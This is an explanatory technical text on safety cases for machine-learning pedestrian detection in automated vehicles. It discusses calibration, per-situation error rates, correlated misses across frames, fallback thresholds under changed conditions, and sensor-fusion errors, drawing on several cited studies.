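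A safety argument can fail even when its tests went well. To analyse such failures, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) separates confidence in the argument's context, evidence and inference. Take the argument "the ECE on 20,000 winter pictures was 0.01, so the brake can rely on the pedestrian score in winter". The context is sound if the pictures match the winter roads that the car will use, and the evidence is sound if the labels are correct and the pictures are independent. Even then, the inference is unsound, because the ECE usually concerns only the winning class, and a classifier with perfect top-class calibration can still understate the pedestrian score sixfold. Testing on another 20,000 pictures would make the ECE more precise but would not fix the inference.

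Burton and Herd also grade uncertainty on four levels. The lowest is randomness in the world, followed by the statistical error of an estimate, gaps in the evidence, and ignorance of the structure that produces the outcomes. A confidence interval around an ECE addresses only the two lowest levels. It can't show whether the test lacked pictures of snow, or whether the engineers know why the network fails on winter roads. Burton and Herd argue that a softmax value needs supporting evidence because it may not indicate the probability of being right, since training and use often violate the assumptions of learning theory, such as independent samples from an unchanging population.

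Burton and Herd find that the most severe uncertainty for a pedestrian recogniser lies in the definition of the task, because nobody can fully describe what counts as a pedestrian. A detector of unfamiliar inputs has the same problem. Engineers can't state which inputs it should flag without defining which ones are familiar, and the detector is hard to test because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Burton and Herd suggest stricter limits on where the system operates, more observation in use, and a simpler requirement to detect all obstacles, human or not. That requirement would remove the need for a pedestrian score, but a system that braked for every obstacle would also brake for the cones and animals that SMIRK's designers wanted their system to ignore.

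A test set can also miss a weakness that its pictures rarely expose. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) write the safety case as a contract in which the network meets stated guarantees with at least a given probability if stated assumptions about the surroundings hold. They then ask whether each piece of evidence could have revealed the relevant faults. For example, they trained a small convolutional network on street scenes and looked for channels in its hidden layers that respond to the lower half of a pedestrian. On 383 test images, the ten channels they list were active in 80% to 85% of cases. When they masked the lower half of each pedestrian, the same channels were active in only 5% to 25%.

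Counting missed pedestrians would not explain such a dependence, and would barely reveal it if few people in the test stood behind pushchairs or parked cars. However, the experiment is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose those channels because they respond to the lower body, so a drop was to be expected, and they don't report how many more pedestrians the network missed.

### What each use of a score requires

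| Use | Claim in the safety case | What engineers have to measure | What defeats the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence before release | Answers in a stated score range are wrong no more often than a stated rate | Errors on independent drives, separately for each condition | Repeated frames, a different mix of conditions, conditions missing from the test |
| Trigger for a fallback | The trigger catches enough dangerous errors, and the fallback is safer than the answer | Dangerous errors that get through, right answers lost, harm from the fallback | Confident errors, objects without a score, too many needless fallbacks |
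| Input to sensor fusion or planning | The score is a correct probability, and the software combines it correctly with the other inputs | Calibration of the combined result, and how often sensors err together | Inflated scores, shared errors, the same information counted twice |

Only fusion and planning need calibrated scores. Engineers can count errors within a fixed score range even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. A fallback needs only scores that tend to be lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones, and a threshold that still works under the conditions of use.

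### Error rates for each situation

The difficulty with counting is that a total can hide a bad situation. CUBICS, the method of Herd and colleagues, therefore divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a separate estimate for each. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimated success rate is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2),

and the stated uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). The added 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting assumption of one half. The observations can come from a network that runs in "shadow mode", where its outputs have no effect on the car. If the system is unsure of the situation, it divides each observation. With an 80% chance of fog, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure in clear weather.

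Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on those rates. This confirms the method's arithmetic in a simulation built to satisfy its assumptions. They then applied the method to a current object detector, using the people in the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of road scenes.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Stated uncertainty |
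| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A safety case that quoted only the total would report a detection rate of 65.3% with almost no uncertainty, and would omit that the detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog. Herd and colleagues also combine the separate estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. The combined rate is the same, but its stated uncertainty is 21 times that of the simple total because it includes the uncertainty from situations with few tests.

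The paper places the fog result among cases where performance seems adequate but needs more testing, which is too generous. If the 22 people were independent cases, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 8% to 45%, well below the rate on clear days. The true interval is probably wider because people in the same picture share the same fog, but an engineer should still treat the result as a likely failure until better data show otherwise.

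Wrong weather labels can make a detector look better in fog than it is. Herd and colleagues moved clear-day results into the fog category to imitate a faulty weather classifier, and the fog estimate rose. By their formula, moving just 1% of the clear-day cases, about 42 people, would double the fog estimate from 0.25 to 0.51. The stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, making the inflated estimate look more certain, although Herd and colleagues report that the uncertainty increases.

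They acknowledge other limits. The method counts missing a distant, half-hidden person as heavily as missing someone directly in front of the car. It never discounts old observations, even if the detector's performance has drifted. The number of situations also grows quickly as properties are added. Ten properties with three possible values each make 59,049 situations. By the 3/n bound, supporting a claim of at most 1% error in every situation would take about 18 million independent cases without an error.

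### Several frames of the same pedestrian

A car photographs a pedestrian many times as it approaches, so later frames may make up for a miss. Willers and colleagues note that missing an object in a single frame may do no harm, because tracking software can bridge the gap, but that misses in several consecutive frames are much more severe. The probability of consecutive misses depends on whether misses in different frames are independent.

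Suppose the classifier misses a pedestrian with a probability of 0.01 per frame. If misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. If they are fully correlated, the classifier misses the same pedestrians in every frame, and the probability is still 0.01. In an intermediate case, the classifier might miss one pedestrian in 200 in every frame because of dark clothing, and miss everyone else independently in about one frame in 200, which again gives a miss rate of 0.01 per frame.

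| Pattern of misses | One frame | Three frames in a row | Ten frames in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 10^(−20) |
| Half from people it never recognises | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Fully correlated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the dark clothing example, three misses in a row are about 5,000 times as likely as the independent calculation implies, and a faster camera wouldn't help. A per-frame test can't distinguish the three patterns, but engineers can look at pedestrians missed in one frame and count how often the classifier also misses them in the next. If misses were independent, that would happen one time in a hundred, so a few hundred misses would be enough to refute independence. Directly supporting the one-in-a-million claim would take about three million independent encounters without a triple miss.

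In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives a neural network's maximum miss rate from the safety objective of an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The system may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. Pai treats the images as independent and uses the binomial formula to calculate that a miss rate of up to 0.124 per image would meet the objective. He sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000 operations.

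If the misses were fully correlated, a network with a miss rate of 0.1 would fail to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate of 2 in 10,000. Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets requirements, which engineers must then verify on real, dependent sequences. His limit of 0.1 is still a useful target for developers, but a network can meet it and fail the safety objective. The decisive test is to count failures over whole approaches to a sign. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 2 in 10,000 would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

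### A score that triggers a fallback

A low-confidence trigger that performs very well in a test can still fire too often to be usable on the road. At ten frames per second, a trigger that fires on 1% of frames fires six times a minute on average, though the alarms may come in clusters. A fallback such as handing control to the driver can also fail for the same reason as the classifier. If the classifier misses 1% of pedestrians and the driver fails to react to 1% of hazards, the combined risk is 1 in 10,000 only if the failures are independent. Fog affects both the camera and the driver. The driver may also be inattentive, as in the Tempe crash, when the operator was looking at a screen.

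Willers and colleagues list reliable confidence as a way to mitigate five of their nine safety concerns, including unrepresentative data, change over time, rare critical situations and sensitivity to disturbances. For example, a car that could detect an unusual situation could slow down. But in the experiments, confidence was least reliable in these circumstances. If a safety case relies on low confidence to flag errors in snow, it needs evidence from data collected in snow that confidence falls when the classifier is wrong.

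Patel and Jung tested whether a threshold chosen under one condition still works under another. Their detector finds cars in lidar data and discards any detection whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold. One uncertainty measure is 1 minus the average confidence of four separately trained networks, and the other rises as the networks disagree about an object's position and size. For each frame, they calculated the share of accepted detections that were false, then averaged it over frames. Using a method from the same family as Gogulapati's risk control, they chose a threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, that would keep this average below a limit with 95% probability. They then applied the same threshold in another condition, such as rain, and computed a confidence interval for the new average. The threshold passed if the whole interval lay below the limit and failed if the whole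 interval lay above it. Otherwise, the result was inconclusive.

They ran 240 such tests on two public collections, KITTI and nuScenes. When they counted every frame as an independent trial, 168 of the tests were conclusive. With a limit of 10%, thresholds transferred from near to distant objects or from clear weather to rain consistently failed for at least one of the two measures. In the rain test they describe in most detail, the average share of false detections rose from 9% to 17%, while the AUROC of the confidence-based measure went from 0.844 to 0.856. An engineer who monitored only the ranking, which was as good as before, would not have noticed that the threshold no longer worked. Rain increased the number of false detections and changed how they were distributed across frames, but the AUROC doesn't measure either change.

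With a limit of 1%, the transferred thresholds that passed kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Some kept almost none, and passed because they rejected nearly all detections, both correct and false. If a safety case reported only the false detections, such a threshold would look like a success.

But frames from one drive are not independent, and when Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence as one trial, only 5 of the 240 tests remained conclusive, all of them passes at the 10% limit. For a 1% limit, engineers need at least 299 independent sequences without a false detection to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, for every condition. The nuScenes validation data contain 150 sequences, 24 of which show rain in daylight. The failures in rain are therefore plausible but unproven, and two standard datasets for automated driving research are too small to confirm them or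 rule them out.

The study covers false detections of cars, which correspond to the brake's "ghost" hazard. A stricter threshold keeps more real objects from reaching the planning software, so Patel and Jung call for a second target that limits missed objects, tested separately under each condition. If a threshold fails in rain, they suggest choosing a separate one for rain, finding one that passes in all conditions, or excluding rain from the operational design domain. A separate threshold requires a rain sensor, and the safety case must account for that sensor's errors.

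### An inflated score in sensor fusion

Sensor fusion combines the evidence of several sensors into one estimate, and it is where a badly calibrated score can do the most harm. Suppose a car has an ordinary camera and a heat-sensitive one, and each gives a probability that an object is a pedestrian rather than a cone. Odds are the probability of a pedestrian divided by the probability of a cone. If the two sensors' readings are independent for any given type of object, the correct rule is

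combined odds = camera odds × heat-camera odds / prior odds,

where the prior odds reflect how common pedestrians are among such objects. Let pedestrians and cones be equally common, so that the prior odds are 1. The object is a pedestrian, and the heat camera correctly reports 0.95, or odds of 19. The ordinary camera sees a dark shape and favours "cone".

| Ordinary camera's pedestrian score | Camera odds | Combined odds | Combined probability | Does the car brake above 0.1? |
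| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 1/9 | 2.11 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 1/49 | 0.39 | 0.28 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 1/999 | 0.019 | 0.019 | No |

If one in ten images like this one shows a pedestrian, then the correct pedestrian score is 0.10 and the car should brake. An overconfident network that gives a score of 0.001 still labels the image "cone", but its score overrides the sensor that was right. The gap between the logits is about three times as large at 0.001 as at 0.10, a difference that longer training or an unsuitable temperature can produce.

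A designer could limit the damage by raising any pedestrian score below 0.02 to 0.02 before passing it on. The car in the last row would then brake. But the camera could no longer overrule the heat camera when the heat camera is mistaken, so the car would brake more often when no pedestrian is there. Averaging the two probabilities would also protect the pedestrian, since the average of 0.001 and 0.95 is about 0.48. But with a threshold of 0.1, the car would brake whenever either sensor's score exceeded 0.2.

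Combining well-calibrated scores doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated result. Two cameras might each classify an object as a cone rather than a pedestrian, with a correct confidence of 0.90. If their readings are independent, the combined confidence should be 0.988. If the second camera has nearly the same view and always makes the same mistakes, it adds no information, so the confidence should stay at 0.90. A fusion rule that assumes independence would then understate the probability of a pedestrian by a factor of eight. Software that multiplies the evidence from successive frames makes the same error, and the error accumulates faster.

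Mishandling the prior odds can also cause an error. Suppose one object in five is a pedestrian and neither of two sensors has any information about the object ahead. Both should report a probability of 0.20, and the correct combined probability is also 0.20, so the car brakes. If the designer multiplies the sensors' odds but forgets to divide by the prior odds, the combined odds are 1/16, a probability of 0.06, and the car drives on even though neither sensor has provided evidence against a pedestrian.

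To support a claim about fusion, engineers therefore have to record all the sensors together, with labels from a better source, and test the calibration of the combined score. They also need enough cases in which one sensor was wrong, because fusion is meant to correct those errors. Separate calibration reports from the suppliers of two cameras can't show how often both cameras miss the same person.

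### Limited and open environments

Calibrated scores can reasonably serve as supporting evidence within a stated operational design domain. Willers and colleagues call reliable confidence a vital enabler of a safety argument, even though it doesn't improve the classifier's answers. Conditions are favourable for Pai's aircraft system, which looks for one type of sign at up to 85 metres and no more than 30 knots. The pilots remain the main protection, so the analysis rates a missing alert as a minor failure. Engineers could collect data from approaches to such signs at many airports, in each kind of weather, and check whether the scores remain calibrated. Burton and Herd cite an earlier safety case for a simple learned function in chassis control, whose developers could make a convincing argument because they knew the environment and the model well.

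Burton and Herd hold that a convincing safety argument "is not conceivable based on current methods and technologies" when the environment is highly unpredictable, the task is loosely defined and the model is opaque. Pedestrian recognition by a deep network in unrestricted city traffic fits that description. If the environment and the task are uncertain but engineers understand the system's behaviour well, continued testing may eventually give enough confidence. A convincing argument may also be possible for an opaque network with a simple, well-defined task.

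Their paper is theoretical, so this conclusion is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and it dates from 2023. The two proposals from 2026 give little reason to revise it. CUBICS makes gaps in the evidence visible, but Herd and colleagues state that it cannot detect conditions missing from the list of situations. Patel and Jung provide a test for conditions that engineers have named, but they had too little data to support a limit of 1% for any of them.

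The two positions are compatible as long as the car stays within its stated domain, so much depends on how the car can check that it has. A clock, a map and a rain sensor can confirm, without using the classifier's scores, that the car is on a mapped street, by day, in dry weather, but no such instrument can confirm that every object ahead resembles something in the training data. For example, a person in a carnival costume may step onto a mapped street on a dry afternoon. Restricting the domain reduces the variety of light and weather far more than the variety of people and objects. For people and objects, the argument therefore has to rely on something other than the score, such as low speed or a second sensor that doesn't share the camera's errors.

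Burton and Herd propose starting with tight restrictions and relaxing them as evidence from use accumulates. The car maker could run the classifier in shadow mode at night, count its misses, and allow night driving only once the count supports it. The same records can also reveal a new triggering condition, which may mean tighter limits or withdrawing the system until the argument holds again. Burton and Herd also require evidence that an improvement in one property has not caused an unacceptable loss in another. After retraining the network, the company therefore has to show that the old night results still apply to the new weights before combining them with new ones, or else restart the count.
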